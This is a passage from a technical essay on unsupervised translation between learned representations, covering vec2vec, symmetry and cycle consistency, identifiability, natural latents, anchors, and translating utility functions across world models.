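With about 26,000 passages on each side, this found the right passage 96–100% of the time across the same 20 translations. From GTR to E5 it scored 98%, compared with 84% for vec2vec. A run takes less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec takes one to seven days on a graphics card.

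The method works partly because it never has to match thousands of points without constraints, which is very hard. Twenty clusters can still pair up in about 2 × 10^18 ways, but they lie far apart, so they can be matched despite a lot of distortion, and a simple search often finds the right pairing.

The other part is the restriction to rotations and reflections, which prevents passages from being matched independently. A free matching can exchange two similar passages and leave the rest unchanged. But a rotation or reflection that exchanges passages x and y has to reverse the direction from x to y, and it reverses that direction for every other passage too. The exchange therefore fits well only if the whole cloud of points looks much the same after the reversal. This removes most of the local ambiguities that make a free matching of crowded points unreliable. The restriction is useful only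 if the true translation is close to a rotation, which seems to be the case for these text encoders but may not be for very different systems.

For one pair, GTR and GTE, using 20 clusters often led to a worse solution with accuracy around 90%, so Dar used 30 clusters instead.

### Pictures and words

Translation between different kinds of input is a harder test, since vision and language networks agree mostly on coarse structure. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* describes earlier work that aligned speech with text through adversarial training and a refinement step, which performed somewhat worse than methods that use paired data. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tried to match classes of pictures to their names. For each class, they averaged a vision network's vectors for all the pictures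 and a language model's vectors for several phrases that name the class. They then looked for the pairing of picture classes with names that gave the smallest total squared difference between the two models' tables of distances.

With ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks, there are only 3.6 million pairings, so a computer can find the best one with certainty. The best vision network, DINOv2, reached 80% accuracy on one set of pictures and 100% on another, where guessing gives 10%. Because the search was exact, the errors on the first set show that a wrong pairing fitted at least as well as the true one.

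The best pairing was also fragile. When Schnaus and colleagues computed the averages from different random subsets of the pictures, the accuracy for one combination of networks had a mean of 69.5% and a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. The true classes didn't change between trials, and the distances changed only a little. One would expect this if the best pairing scored only slightly better than others, because small errors in the distances could then make a different pairing score best.

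In another ten-class test, the exact optimum was the correct pairing every time, but the weaker algorithms failed. A standard Gromov-Wasserstein solver never found the optimum and averaged 33.5% accuracy. Approximate pairings were of little use here, even when their mismatch was fairly low.

For larger problems, Schnaus and colleagues searched sets of 100 classes for groups whose distances agree well between the two networks. Within these groups, they could match up to about 40 classes accurately. The experiment shows that some fairly large sets of concepts have a recoverable translation between vision and language networks, but someone who didn't already know which name belongs to which class could not find these sets. CLIP did best on most of the larger problems, but it had learned from millions of captioned pictures, so paired data had already partly shaped its geometry.

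The same work includes a test on pictures without labels. An algorithm sorted the pictures into ten clusters, and the method matched the clusters to the names. The best combination classified 51.1% of the pictures correctly, which is far above chance but far below what ordinary training achieves.

In one check, they started from the true pairing of pictures and captions and shuffled a growing share of it. The agreement between the two networks fell steadily. It also fell steadily, from a lower starting level, when they used an untrained vision network or raw pixel values. A steady fall shows only that the true pairing gives higher agreement than random ones on average, which is not enough to show that searching for the pairing with the highest agreement would find the true one.

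### Concepts and colours in people

Psychologists had already asked whether the relations between concepts in one mind are enough to match them to the concepts in another. In 2002, Robert Goldstone and Brian Rogosky described ABSURDIST, a program that translates between two systems using only the similarities within each. In their simulations, these similarities could be enough, but they were much more effective when combined with a little outside information about which concepts correspond.

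In 2020, Brett Roads and Bradley Love applied the idea to concept systems derived from real text, images and sound. They argued that each concept has a distinctive pattern of relations that recurs across systems, and that alignment gets easier as the number of concepts grows. The results for random points support the second claim only in part, because in low dimensions extra points crowd together and make matching harder.

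Colour is a low-dimensional case. Kawakita and colleagues used a Gromov-Wasserstein method to match colours between groups of people. The method largely found the right matches between groups with typical colour vision, but did no better than chance between a typical and a colour-blind group. In a 2024 study, some of the same researchers matched human colour judgments to those of two OpenAI models. GPT-4's colours aligned well with those of people with typical vision, while GPT-3.5's aligned less well.

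A failed match can mean that two systems differ or only that the search got stuck. For the colour-blind group, a real difference is more plausible because the same procedure had succeeded elsewhere with the same 93 colours under nearly identical conditions. The word-translation experiments lacked such a comparison at first, so a stuck search could easily be mistaken for a difference between languages.

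### Why a round trip cannot detect an exchange

In all these experiments, the researchers had the true pairs and could check the translations against them. Unpaired translation would be most useful where no true pairs are known, so its success there has to be judged by the method's own measures. The most appealing of these is cycle consistency, which tests whether a concept translated from A to B and back returns to where it started. Passing this test seems to rule out serious errors.

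Suppose four points P, Q, R and S lie at 0, 1, 5 and 6 on a line, and the translation into a copy of them reverses their order, so that P goes to the copy of S and Q to the copy of R. If the translation back also reverses the order, every point returns to its original position. The cycle loss is then zero, even though every translation is wrong.

The general argument is short. Let F translate from A to B and G from B to A. Let s be a self-symmetry of A, and define a second pair of translations by

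F′ = F ∘ s and G′ = s⁻¹ ∘ G

so that F′ applies the exchange before translating and G′ undoes it afterwards. Starting from B, the round trip is

F′(G′(y)) = F(s(s⁻¹(G(y)))) = F(G(y))

and so it is exactly what it was before. Starting from A, it is s⁻¹(G(F(s(x)))), which equals x whenever G and F return every point home. If they leave small errors, s preserves the size of each error and only changes which point it belongs to, so the total stays the same.

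When round trips are perfect, the argument applies to any one-to-one rearrangement of A, symmetric or not, so the cycle term alone cannot distinguish a sensible translation from a random shuffle with a matching reverse shuffle. The other terms in vec2vec exclude most shuffles, because the adversarial term requires the translated cloud to look like the genuine one and the preservation term requires the dot products to stay the same. But a self-symmetry leaves both the cloud and its dot products unchanged. The reconstruction term doesn't exclude it either, since A's input network can make the exchange and A's output network can undo it. The right translation and the exchanged one therefore have the same total loss, and further training will not favour the right one.

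Cycle consistency still helps in finding a translation. *Two Way Adversarial Unsupervised Word Translation* (2019) found that learning the forward and backward maps together generally improved word translation, and vec2vec failed without its cycle term. Cycle consistency rules out maps that send many concepts to the same point, because no backward map could separate them again.

### What repeated runs show

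If a system has a symmetry, searches from random starting points should find different translations in different runs. Agreement across restarts is therefore evidence about uniqueness, unlike a low cycle loss. If two translations fit equally well and each run is equally likely to find either, the probability that k runs all agree is 2^(1 − k), which is one in four for three runs and about one in 500 for ten.

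Dar ran mini-vec2vec three times for each of the 20 translations. The first rough rotation varied between runs, but the refined rotations had almost the same average cosine. Equal cosines alone are weak evidence that the runs found the same translation, because a translation and its mirror image would also have equal cosines. The accuracies are stronger evidence, because two runs that each translate 98% of the passages correctly must agree on at least 96% of them. Three runs are few for any one pair of encoders, but across 20 translations a widespread symmetry would almost certainly have caused at least one run to have very low accuracy. This is good evidence that the translation between each pair of these encoders is unique, at least among rotations.

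Agreement between runs is limited evidence. The runs all use the same algorithm, which may favour one of two equally good translations for reasons unrelated to correctness. A second translation may also be hard to reach from a random start, or may differ from the first only in having a few neighbouring concepts swapped. Even a unique translation can be wrong, like the one that paired Ana's red with Ben's pink.

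Twelve of vec2vec's 15 runs fell short of 80% accuracy. They may have found other translations that fit equally well, or they may have failed to converge. Comparing the losses would distinguish these cases. If the unsuccessful runs ended with clearly higher losses, the search failed, and someone without any pairs could have discarded those runs. If their losses were as low as those of the three successful runs, the translation isn't unique by the method's own measure of fit. Jha and colleagues report the accuracies of these runs but not their losses, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

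### How paired data gets in

A method that trains without paired examples still depends on them if a researcher uses accuracy on known pairs to choose its settings or to pick the best of, say, 15 runs. Jha and colleagues don't state how they picked the best of their runs, and their method scored 0% without tuned settings, so it is hard to know how well it would work for someone who had no pairs to check against. Changing the number of clusters for a difficult pair raises the same issue on a smaller scale.

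To guard against failed searches, Conneau and colleagues translated the 10,000 most frequent words, averaged the cosine between each word's mapped vector and the vector of its supposed translation, and kept the version with the highest average. This calculation uses no true pairs, and the average tracked the real accuracy during training. It is a good safeguard against failed searches, but it doesn't protect against a symmetric exchange, which leaves the average unchanged.

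Picking one of 15 runs conveys at most log₂ 15, or about 4 bits, while specifying the full pairing of 8,192 passages takes about 95,000 bits. The choice of run alone therefore can't explain vec2vec's accuracy, and the geometry clearly accounts for nearly all of it. But a system with a single mirror symmetry has two equally good translations, and choosing between them takes only one bit, which the choice of run could supply.

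## What makes a translation unique: assumptions, known pairs and further structure

Distances alone cannot distinguish a translation from its mirror image. The one bit of information needed to choose between them can come from an assumption about how the data arose, a known pair of concepts, or a relation other than distance.

Identifiability theorems show what assumptions contribute to uniqueness. A representation is identifiable if the data and the assumptions fix it up to a stated freedom, such as rotation or reordering. Most of these theorems compare what a network has learned with the true variables behind the data. Others, as *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) notes, compare two learned representations. Both kinds are relevant to translation. If two networks each recover the true variables up to reordering, we can translate from the first network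 to the true variables and then to the second, so the translation between the networks is also fixed up to reordering.

### Independent factors are not enough

Suppose a collection of pictures varies in just two ways, the size of a shape and its brightness, and the two are independent. A network can describe each picture by two independent numbers without having found size and brightness. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that if the pictures can depend on the factors in any nonlinear way, infinitely many pairs of independent numbers describe them equally well.

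Such a pair is easy to construct. Size and brightness can each be spread evenly between 0 and 1, independently of each other. Stretching each scale so that its values follow a bell curve makes the cloud of points perfectly round. Rotating the cloud by 45 degrees then leaves its shape unchanged, and the two new coordinates are again independent. Squeezing each coordinate back to an even spread between 0 and 1 gives a pair that looks statistically just like the original, but each new number depends on both size and brightness. Any other angle would have worked too. With the 45-degree rotation, a picture with size 0.84 and brightness 0.16 gets the numbers 0.50 and 0.92.

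The round cloud has infinitely many self-symmetries, and by the counting theorem each gives another translation. More pictures don't help, because all these translations predict the same pictures. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved a similar result in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018). They showed that disentanglement, which means training a network to separate the factors behind its data, is impossible without labels unless one builds in assumptions about both the models and the data. In their experiments, they also found no apparent way to identify the well-disentangled models without supervision.

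Stronger assumptions can narrow the set of possible translations. If the data are a linear mixture of independent factors, and at most one of the factors follows a bell curve, linear independent component analysis (ICA) recovers the factors up to their order, sign and scale. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) starts from near-identifiability, which means that retraining a model gives the same representation up to a simple transformation and a small error. When that transformation is a rigid motion, linear ICA can reduce it to a reordering of the axes with some signs reversed. In three dimensions, this leaves 3! × 2³ = 48 possibilities instead of infinitely many rotations. The paper reports that ICA also works this way on ordinary pretrained models. An asymmetric distribution of values along an axis would then determine that axis's sign.

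### Networks that make the same predictions

Many networks, including language models such as GPT-2 and ordinary image classifiers, end in the same way. They assign a vector f(x) to each input x and a vector g(y) to each possible output y, and compute

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′)), summed over all outputs y′

In a language model, x is the text so far and y is the next word fragment. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, showed that a large family of such models is identifiable up to a linear map. If two networks give the same probability to every output for every input, then

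f(x) = A f′(x) for every x

where f′ belongs to the second network and A is a single invertible matrix.

The proof takes a few lines. Choose a reference output y₀. The formula for p gives

log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀))

The left-hand side is the same for both networks, so f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀)) equals f′(x) · (g′(y) − g′(y₀)). With d dimensions, d suitable outputs give d such equations, which can be solved for f(x) as a linear function of f′(x). This requires the vectors to vary in every direction of the space, which is called a diversity condition. GPT-2 meets it easily because it has about 50,000 possible outputs and only on the order of a thousand dimensions.

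As with the linear autoencoders described earlier, this freedom can change distances. Doubling the first coordinate of every f(x) and halving that of every g(y) leaves all the predictions unchanged, so a linear map can translate perfectly between two networks whose geometries differ.

The theorem also requires a known correspondence between the two networks' inputs and outputs. Nobody can check that two networks make the same predictions about the same text without first deciding what counts as the same text. If one network was trained on English and the other on an unknown language, nobody can state this premise without a dictionary.

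### Nearly the same predictions

Real networks never agree exactly, and *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* proves that near-agreement in output probabilities does not guarantee similar representations. It measures agreement by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average log ratio of the two networks' probabilities, with each output weighted by the probability that the first network gives it.

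The counterexample starts from a classifier in which each class has its own direction and the pictures of a class cluster around that direction. A second classifier has the same directions but assigns them to different classes, and its clusters move accordingly. Lengthening all the output vectors makes both classifiers more confident of the right answer, so their predictions converge, but the clusters stay where they are. In a simulation, lengthening the vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean CCA correlation between the representations never rose above 0.001.

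This happens because unlikely outputs contribute almost nothing to the divergence, whereas the proof of linear identifiability uses all outputs equally. A network that assigns nearly all its probability to "cat" for a picture may give "truck" a probability of one in a million or one in a billion. The difference hardly affects the divergence, but it changes the log ratio in the proof by 6.9.

So two networks can both come arbitrarily close to the best possible training loss and still have dissimilar representations. The image classifiers that placed trucks next to different classes are an example among trained networks. Their test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but their mean CCA correlation was 0.55. Although they performed about equally well, their predictions differed, with a KL divergence of about 1.1, which isn't small.

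The same work gives a stricter measure that does guarantee similar representations. It compares log probabilities without discounting rare outputs. If two models differ by at most ε on this measure, their d-dimensional representations differ by at most 2dε, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means unrelated. The bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2d), which is 0.25 in two dimensions and 0.0005 in 1,000. The two image classifiers differed by about 1.55, which is too large for the bound to be useful. However, the bound isn't tight, and in experiments on artificial data, this measure and the difference between representations rose and fell together even where the bound was too loose to be informative.

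### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell ask instead what makes a single concept translatable. They treat a concept as a latent, a variable that appears in an agent's model but that the agent doesn't observe directly. Suppose Ana and Ben agree on the probabilities of everything they might observe in two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but explain those observations with different latents. A latent can meet two conditions:

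- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent once one knows the latent, so it explains everything that connects them.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines the latent, and so does X₂ alone.

A latent that meets both conditions is called natural. Temperature is an example for two well-separated portions of a gas at equilibrium. Either portion is enough for a very good estimate of the temperature, and given the temperature, the details of one portion provide almost no information about the other.

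If Ana's latent is natural and Ben's latent satisfies mediation, then Ana's latent is a function of Ben's. X₁ and X₂ are independent given the value of Ben's latent. Ana's latent is a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂, so it is independent of itself given Ben's latent. Only a constant is independent of itself, so each value of Ben's latent allows just one value of Ana's.

No condition weaker than redundancy would give Ana this guarantee, as long as her own latent satisfies mediation. Ben could use X₁ itself as his latent, because once X₁ is known, X₂ adds no information about it. He could also use X₂. Ana's latent is a function of his in both cases only if X₁ and X₂ each determine it, which is the redundancy condition.

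If both latents are natural, each is a function of the other, so the translation is one-to-one. It is also unique, because each value of Ana's latent must translate to the value of Ben's that occurs with the same observations.

The argument doesn't require Ana's latent to satisfy mediation. This is useful when specifying a goal, because anything people can read off from each of two separate parts of the world can be computed from any model that fully explains how those parts are connected, however strange the model's concepts are.

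Small errors in the conditions lead to small errors in the translation. If Ben's latent leaves at most ε_med bits of the connection between the parts of the world unexplained, and each part leaves at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about Ana's latent, then Ben's latent leaves at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about Ana's. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. The concept is whether the first batch had more heads or more tails. The second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about this, on average, so knowing the coin's bias leaves at most 0.12 bits.

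### How natural can a concept be?

Exact natural latents hardly ever exist. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) gives a simple example. If X₁ is a fair coin toss and X₂ is a copy of it, the outcome of the toss is a natural latent. Now suppose a fresh toss replaces the copy 1% of the time. X₁ and X₂ still share 0.955 bits of information, but no varying quantity can be computed with certainty from each of them, so the only redundant latents are constants.

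*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) works out how close one can get when X₁ and X₂ are noisy, bell-shaped views of the same thing. It defines the remainder as what the second view would still reveal about the concept to someone who has seen only the first. For any concept and any two views,

sum of the two remainders = information the concept carries about the views − information the views share + agreement the concept leaves unexplained

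A concept that explains all the agreement makes the last term zero. But a full explanation of a correlation generally carries more information than the correlation does. For views with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, the excess approaches one bit as the views become more alike, leaving half a bit on each side. The excess disappears only if the views are identical. Leaving some agreement unexplained helps, but even the best balance for nearly identical views leaves errors of about a fifth of a bit.

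A biased die gives the same half bit. Suppose Ana and Ben each roll it many times, and the same number of times. Their results are related only through the bias. Adding Ben's rolls to Ana's would double her sample and halve the variance of her estimate of the bias. That is a gain of ½ log₂ 2, or half a bit, however many rolls she has already made.

Whether half a bit matters depends on the concept. For the bias of a die, half a bit makes Ana's estimate less precise by a factor of about 1.4, which is harmless if she has rolled the die a million times. For a yes-or-no concept, such as whether a person has given consent, half a bit of uncertainty can mean being wrong 11% of the time. The coin example shows that the error rate can be much lower for a coarse yes-or-no concept, because its value is in doubt only when the coin is nearly fair.

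### Small disagreements about the world

Natural latents also depend on Ana and Ben making the same predictions, and here too, nearly matching predictions may not be enough. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a post from the same line of research, describes a channel that carries a million bits. Ana is almost certain the output copies the input, while Ben is almost certain the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. The KL divergence between their beliefs is only about 50 bits, but Ana's natural latent is the whole million-bit message and Ben's is empty.

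The post offers a partial remedy, which is to construct the latents by resampling each part of the data from the others. Ana's and Ben's latents still differ by about a million bits, but their conclusions about what a given latent value implies about the data differ by only about 100 bits on average.

In the comments on the post, one reader doubts that this is a fault. A single decisive experiment can also change which concepts scientists use, even if its result takes only a few bits to report. This seems right, since Ana and Ben have very different ideas of how the channel works, and no theory should translate her concept into one of his. The counterexample is better evidence against KL divergence as a measure of agreement than against natural latents. The reader suggests a measure that also accounts for what would happen if somebody intervened in the system.

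The more serious limitation for unpaired translation is that Ana and Ben must already agree on what X₁ and X₂ are. *Condensation and relevance* makes this point about natural latents and a related theory, condensation, which both derive the correspondence of many concepts from the assumed correspondence of a few given variables. In the coin example, if Ben's records used two unknown symbols instead of "heads" and "tails", his "biased towards heads" could be Ana's "biased towards tails", and every probability would still fit. Wentworth and Lorell also acknowledge that even when the theorem guarantees a translation, agents have to work out which words refer to which latents over which parts of the world.

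### Translation with no shared observations

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, consider the harder case, in which nothing is shared in advance. They are motivated by the problem of understanding sperm whales. They assume a collection of source texts and a measure of how plausible any English text is as a translation, which a language model might supply. Their method chooses the translator whose output is most plausible overall. They define a translator's error as the share of texts on which it differs from a hypothetical correct translator.

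In their first model, a language is a random network of facts, such as which animal eats which. The source language has r concepts, which correspond to some of the n concepts in the target language. Each target concept has k links on average, and α measures how far the two languages agree about the facts, from 0 to 1. Given m source sentences, the error is at most a constant times

(log n)/(α²k) + (1/α) √((r log n)/m)

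More sentences shrink only the second term. The first term remains because some ambiguities can't be resolved by any amount of text, for example when several triangles of concepts look alike. This term shrinks when concepts have more links, so richer languages are easier to translate in this model. Simulations with artificial languages were consistent with this.

An example adapted from the paper shows how relations remove ambiguities. In English, sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, and herring eat mysids (small crustaceans). In Welsh, *siarc* eats *eog* and *eog* eats *bennog*. Knowing only that one animal in each pair eats the other, without knowing which, leaves four ways to match the three Welsh words to the English chain. Knowing which animal does the eating leaves two: shark–salmon–herring and salmon–herring–mysid. English also has the sentence "sharks eat sharks", and Welsh has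 the same sentence about *siarc*, which leaves only the first match.

The second model assumes no structure in the language at all. Instead, the world rules out a random share α of all texts as nonsense in both languages, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow". A wrong translator will sooner or later produce nonsense. If there are N candidate translators and T possible source texts, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

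error ≤ (6/α) × max(1/m, 16/T) × ln(6N/δ)

Suppose that α is 0.1, T is a million, m is 100,000 and δ is 0.01. If only the pairing of 20 words is unknown, N is 20! and the error is at most about 5%. If the translator may pair the million texts in any way, N is 1,000,000! and the bound on the error is far above 100%. This is a mathematical reason to restrict the candidates, as mini-vec2vec did by considering only rotations and reflections.

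Like the noise thresholds for matching points, both bounds exclude the computation needed for the search. They also rely on randomness, and random systems have almost no symmetries. If a real language contains interchangeable concepts, these theorems don't guarantee that those concepts can be told apart.

Goldwasser and colleagues expect wrong translations to become noticeable over a long text. If a translator renders "reef" as "ocean basin", a later sentence about sea turtles becomes odd, because there are no turtles that deep. GPT-3 gave one such passage a probability of about 10⁻²⁵, compared with 10⁻²² for the correct version. This works for errors that clash with known facts. But the paper also raises the possibility that two beings could talk through a wrong translator and both find the conversation natural. This would be expected if the translator had swapped two concepts with the same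 relations.

### How many known pairs?

An anchor is a pair of items, one from each system, that are known to correspond. Suppose we lay Ana's sheet of colours over Ben's. One anchor pins the sheet at a point, but it can still turn. A second stops it turning, but we can still flip it over about the line through both pins. A third anchor away from that line fixes it. In d dimensions, d + 1 anchors fix a rigid motion if they are in general position, meaning that they don't all lie in a flat slice with fewer dimensions. For 300-dimensional word vectors, that is 301 anchors. Noisy data require more, because errors in the anchors carry over into the map. The supervised word-translation map in Conneau and colleagues' experiments used 5,000.

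This count leaves out the other concepts, whose distances also help determine the translation. If the distances have already narrowed the choice to a few translations, far fewer anchors are enough to identify the right one. Ana's rectangle of colours has four perfect translations, and each sends red to a different dot, so a single anchor for red determines the rest. The points at 0, 1, 5 and 6 also need only one anchor.

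Interchangeable concepts have the opposite effect. In the earlier example of ten clusters of five concepts, suppose the noise is larger than the gaps within a cluster. Anchors outside a cluster then don't help tell its members apart, because all five are about equally far from each anchor. Someone has to label four of the five, and the fifth follows by elimination. The ten clusters therefore need 40 labels for 50 concepts, even if the rigid motion is known exactly.

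### Relative representations

Anchors can also replace the search for a map. *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022) describes each item by its similarity to a fixed list of anchors a₁ to a_k:

r(x) = (cos(x, a₁), cos(x, a₂), …, cos(x, a_k))

Each network computes these numbers with its own vectors for the same anchors. Rotating, reflecting or uniformly resizing a representation about the origin leaves the cosines unchanged. If two networks differ only in these ways, their relative representations are identical, and one can compare them without fitting anything. The same idea works with distances. If red, pink and green are the anchors, blue is (5, 4, 3) on both Ana's sheet and Ben's.

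The choice of anchors can matter more than their number. In the earlier five-point example, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (4, 0) lie on a horizontal line, with (3, 1) and (3, −1) on either side of it. If the three points on the line are the anchors, the other two points can't be told apart, because both have distances √10, √5 and √2 to the anchors. A single anchor at (3, 1) is enough to distinguish those two points. *Relative representations* leaves open how best to choose the anchors.

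Comparing cosines also works only if the two representations differ by little more than a rotation. Linear identifiability doesn't guarantee this, even for networks with identical predictions. For example, a linear map that doubles the first coordinate changes the cosine between (1, 1) and (1, 0) from 0.71 to 0.89. As the paper notes, other similarity measures would ignore other changes, but choosing one requires knowing which changes to expect. The paper rightly concludes only that the method can exploit a correspondence between two systems when there is one.

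### A switch and a lamp

Relations other than distance can remove a symmetry without any anchors. Suppose Ana's world model contains a switch and a lamp with faulty wiring. Both are on 45% of the time, both are off 45% of the time, and each is on alone 5% of the time. Ben's model has two variables, U and V, with values 0 and 1 and the same statistics. Four translations fit, because U can be the switch or the lamp, and 1 can mean on or off for both variables.

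An intervention, which sets one variable from outside, distinguishes the switch from the lamp. Turning the switch on makes the lamp be on 90% of the time, but lighting the lamp with a separate battery leaves the switch on only half the time, as before. So if setting U affects V but not the reverse, U is the switch. Transition dynamics, meaning how states follow one another, could also show this, since the lamp changes just after the switch.

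Two translations remain, because swapping on and off for both variables changes none of the effects. No further experiment on these two variables can distinguish them, but a link to perception can. For example, if Ana and Ben both have a light meter, each can identify "on" as the lamp's state when the reading is high.

| What Ana and Ben can compare | Translations that fit |
|---|---|
| how often each combination occurs | 4 |
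| also the effects of interventions, or which variable changes first | 2 |
| also a light meter | 1 |

With interventions, Ana and Ben can compare the direction of cause and effect without shared labels, because that direction is a relation inside each model. But the light meter helps only if they already agree on which reading is high, so it is an anchor.

A system's dynamics can also indicate which concepts are worth translating. Wentworth and Lorell consider systems in which part of the state persists while the rest is quickly scrambled. For example, people might change rooms every hour but almost never change buildings. Knowing someone's room today then helps predict their room next week only by identifying the building. The building is therefore an approximate natural latent between the two times, but the room is not.

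Setting one variable at a time is rarely possible with data such as photographs. *From causal to concept-based representation learning* shows that it can be enough to condition on concepts instead, for example by looking separately at pictures in which the lamp is on. The resulting representation then loses its causal interpretation. Zheng et al. (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, prove that hidden concepts are identifiable if the classes in the data are diverse enough. If this condition holds for only some of the concepts, those can still be identified. Both approaches reduce the need for labels, but they still require data that someone has sorted by concept or class.

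Dynamics and interventions fail when they have the same symmetry as the distances. Replace the switch with a second lamp on the same faulty supply. The two lamps change at the same moment, and setting either one leaves the other alone, so nothing distinguishes them. In general, a self-symmetry s survives the addition of dynamics if

T(s(x), s(y)) = T(x, y) for all states x and y

where T(x, y) is the probability of moving from x to y. For the points P, Q, R and S at 0, 1, 5 and 6, an object that always moves from P to Q to R to S rules out reversing the line. An object that is equally likely to step either way does not.

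The symmetry returns when there are actions whose names are unknown. Suppose an agent can step left or right along the same line. Reversing the line turns every left step into a right step, so a translation that swaps the two actions along with the places fits perfectly. The same ambiguity arises in de Blanc's method for translating goals, which relies on dynamics.

Left and right are also a famous case outside computer science. Nearly all the known laws of physics work equally well in a mirror, so someone who could send only words to a distant civilisation would struggle to explain which hand is left. The exception is the weak nuclear force, as an experiment with radioactive cobalt showed in the 1950s. The two sides could agree on which hand is left if both repeated that experiment or looked at the same lopsided object.

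## When a translation is unique enough to carry values

A utility function can be translated even when the translation between concepts is ambiguous, as long as the possible translations disagree only about concepts that have the same utility. For example, if everyone values two identical lamps equally, nobody needs to tell them apart.

### Utilities that every translation preserves

Let U be a utility function on system A, and let f be a perfect translation from A to B. Then f gives each concept y in B the utility of its counterpart in A, U(f⁻¹(y)). By the counting theorem, any other perfect translation applies a self-symmetry s of A and then f, so it gives y the utility U(s⁻¹(f⁻¹(y))). These two utilities are equal for every y exactly when s maps each concept to one with the same utility. So all perfect translations give the concepts in B the same utilities exactly when U is constant on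 every orbit.

The points P, Q, R and S, at 0, 1, 5 and 6 on a line, have reversal as their only symmetry, so there are two ways to translate them into a copy with the same geometry. If P has a utility of 10 and the other points have 0, the correct translation assigns the 10 to P's counterpart, while the reversed one assigns it to S's. Averaging the two gives 5 to both ends and 0 to the middle points, so the agent goes to an end but has no reason to prefer either. If both ends were worth 10, the translations would agree and the agent would choose correctly with either one.

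Averaging over all the perfect translations replaces a concept's utility with the mean utility of its orbit. This keeps the preference for ends over middles but loses the preference for one end over the other.

If two translations of a utility function differ, one can't be turned into the other by adding a constant, multiplying by a positive number, or both, which are changes that would leave an agent's choices the same. The two translations contain the same numbers in different places, so they have the same highest and lowest values. Any such change that preserves both values must leave every utility as it was.

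A particular choice may not require the full orbit condition. If we add a fifth point at 3, it stays in place when the line is reversed. If this point has the highest utility, both translations send the agent there. The translations map the ends differently, but this matters only if the agent can't reach the fifth point.

### De Blanc's method

De Blanc's paper on ontological crises gives a complete procedure for translating a utility function, which illustrates how symmetry affects translation in practice. His world models have a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent acts, the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the action and the old state, and the agent receives a sensor signal that depends on the new state.

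His translation φ runs from the new model to the old one, and it can be uncertain. It assigns each new state y a probability φ(x | y) of corresponding to each old state x, so the new state's utility is an expected value:

V(y) = Σ φ(x | y) U(x), summed over all old states x

A second map runs from the old model to the new one. The procedure looks for the pair of maps that best lets each model imitate the other. For example, if we translate a state of the new model into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, and translate the result back, we should get what the new model predicts directly. De Blanc measures the mismatch by KL divergence and sums it over all states and actions in both directions, together with the mismatch in the predicted sensor signals.

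In his example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four squares, then discovers that there are five. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The best of ten searches from random starting points matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and split the new middle square almost evenly, 0.503 to 0.496, between the two inner squares of the old corridor. A goal of standing at the right end therefore became utilities of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1 for the five squares from left to right, as intended. A goal of standing on the second square from the left would have become 0, 1, 0.503, 0 and 0, which seems a fair reading, because the old second square now corresponds to one new square and about half of another.

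De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is not practical for large models. Even with nine squares in total, his searches stopped at several different local optima.

The corridor has no symmetry, because the sensors distinguish the two ends and the actions keep their names. De Blanc assumes that the sensors and actions stay fixed, and leaves open what to do if the agent's sensors or motors are replaced. Now suppose that both corridors have four squares, that the sensor reports only "end" or "not end", and that the actions are "outward", a step towards the nearer end, and "inward", a step towards the other end. Matching the squares in order or in reverse then predicts everything perfectly. A half-and-half blend of these two translations does much worse, with a mismatch of 16 bits, one for each of four states and two actions in both directions. A successful search will therefore return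 one of the two perfect translations, depending on where it started, and the agent may go to the wrong end as a result.

De Blanc asks that the translation depend only on the structure of the two models and not on how anyone labels their states. He also asks that it be an isomorphism whenever the models are isomorphic. Both requests sound reasonable, but no rule can satisfy both if the old model has a self-symmetry s that moves something. Relabelling the old states by s leaves the structure unchanged, so a rule that ignores labels has to return a map that s leaves unchanged:

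s ∘ φ = φ

If φ is one-to-one and reaches every old state, this forces s to leave every state in place, which contradicts the assumption. The rule must therefore either blend the possible translations or pick one arbitrarily. When the utility function is constant on every orbit, the choice of translation makes no difference to the agent.

### What an error in utility can cost

Translations that fit only approximately will usually disagree a little about utility. Suppose that two translated utility functions, U₁ and U₂, differ by at most D on every option. The agent maximises U₁ and picks option a, but U₂ is the correct one and its best option is b. Then

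U₂(a) ≥ U₁(a) − D ≥ U₁(b) − D ≥ U₂(b) − 2D

The middle step holds because a is the best option under U₁. Maximising the wrong function therefore loses at most 2D in utility. The bound also covers gambles, because a gamble's expected utilities under the two functions can't differ by more than the utilities of its outcomes do.

The loss can come very close to 2D. For example, if D is 1, U₁ could give 5.01 to a and 5 to b, while U₂ gives 4.01 to a and 6 to b. An agent that maximizes U₁ would pick a, which is 0.01 better than b under U₁ but 1.99 worse under U₂.

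The bound depends on the largest difference, D, not the average. In the earlier world of 1,000 states, swapping the one good state with a worthless one gave an average error of 0.002, but D was 1.

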